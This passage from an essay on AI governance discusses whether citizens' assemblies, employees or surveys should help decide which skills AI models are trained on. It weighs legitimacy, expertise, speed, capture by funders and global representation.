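Employees are harder to ignore than an assembly because they can stop doing the work. In July 2026, employees asked for a say in one capability priority, automated AI research, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They are well placed to raise the subject because they can see how quickly models are taking over research inside their companies. OpenAI still announced its automated research intern two months later, so the letter evidently did not lead it to drop that priority.

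Employees of AI companies are a poor substitute for the public. Most are well-paid technical workers, and many own shares in their employer. They might object strongly to automating their own field but never think to ask about automating bookkeeping. But a public assembly that wanted to discuss automated AI research would need people like them to explain what the developer was planning.

### Legitimacy and neglected needs

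One reason to consult the public is legitimacy. Huang and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that AI should follow principles people widely consider fair, which calls for a fair procedure for choosing them. People who disagree with the outcome may still accept it if they had an equal chance to influence it. For example, a bookkeeper might more readily accept that models will learn to handle invoices first if an assembly that had heard from bookkeepers decided small businesses badly needed the help. She would have much less reason to accept the same decision from a company that profits from it.

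Few Americans seem willing to leave such decisions to the companies. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government, and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic itself concludes that the direction of AI "should not be set only by the companies building it". These figures support outside involvement, but they are not evidence that people would trust a citizens' assembly more than a panel of experts.

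Public input could also identify needs that paying customers overlook. An assembly member who can't afford a subscription has the same vote as a finance director. Members can vote with other people's needs in mind, as the survey respondents may have done when 36% chose help for people with disabilities as a top hope.

### Expertise, speed and capture

Most people know very little about training models. In pilots for the 2023 Anthropic exercise, participants who saw no examples were often confused and proposed statements the organisers couldn't use. This is a good reason not to let an assembly choose graders or set the number of attempts, but a much weaker reason to keep people from comparing needs. Researchers can't use their knowledge of reinforcement learning to decide whether patients or small businesses should come first. They would still have to advise on which skills are feasible and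 what each would cost.

Organisers can also measure how deliberation affects people's views. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law. The lab compared their views with those of control groups. An organiser could do the same when asking which skills models should be trained on, to find out whether the briefings had changed members' priorities.

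Speed is a more serious problem. The French convention took about nine months, and a developer may release several models in that time. An assembly could meet once a year to rank needs, which change more slowly than models, and a smaller standing group could deal with questions between meetings. Even so, an assembly would be of little use in an emergency like those that led to the pauses of 2026.

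Whoever pays for the process may also capture it. AI companies ran or funded most of the exercises described here, and they decided which questions to ask. In its 2023 call for proposals, OpenAI listed manipulation by special interests and "participation washing", or consultation for show, among the things that can undermine a democratic process. Choosing members by lottery makes lobbying harder, because a trade association can't know in advance whom to persuade, but it could still try to influence the experts who brief the members. An independent organiser with its own funding would help, but a developer has little reason to hand over part of its training budget to such an organiser unless a law or a large customer requires it.

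### Whose public

People all over the world use the leading models, which also affect many people who don't use them. Anthropic's 2023 exercise and its large survey covered only Americans. OpenAI's 2025 participants lived in 19 countries, but about a third were in the United States and all had to read English. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press mentions two forums on chatbots and agents with 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India. That is broader but still leaves out most of the world.

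If a 150-member assembly reflected the world's population, about 27 members would come from India and 6 from the United States. Ireland would usually have none. If seats were divided according to how much revenue developers earn in each country, Americans would probably have far more, and the assembly would start to resemble the customer base it was meant to balance. Members would also need interpreters, and some governments might punish citizens who spoke freely.

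National assemblies would be easier to run. Each could control a small part of the training mix. An Indian assembly might choose medical advice in Indian languages, and an American one might choose help with disability claims. But countries with few customers would have little bargaining power, and a developer could decline to take part there. Skills also carry over between fields and countries, so a bookkeeper in Manila could lose work because an assembly in Chicago wanted cheaper accounting for small firms.
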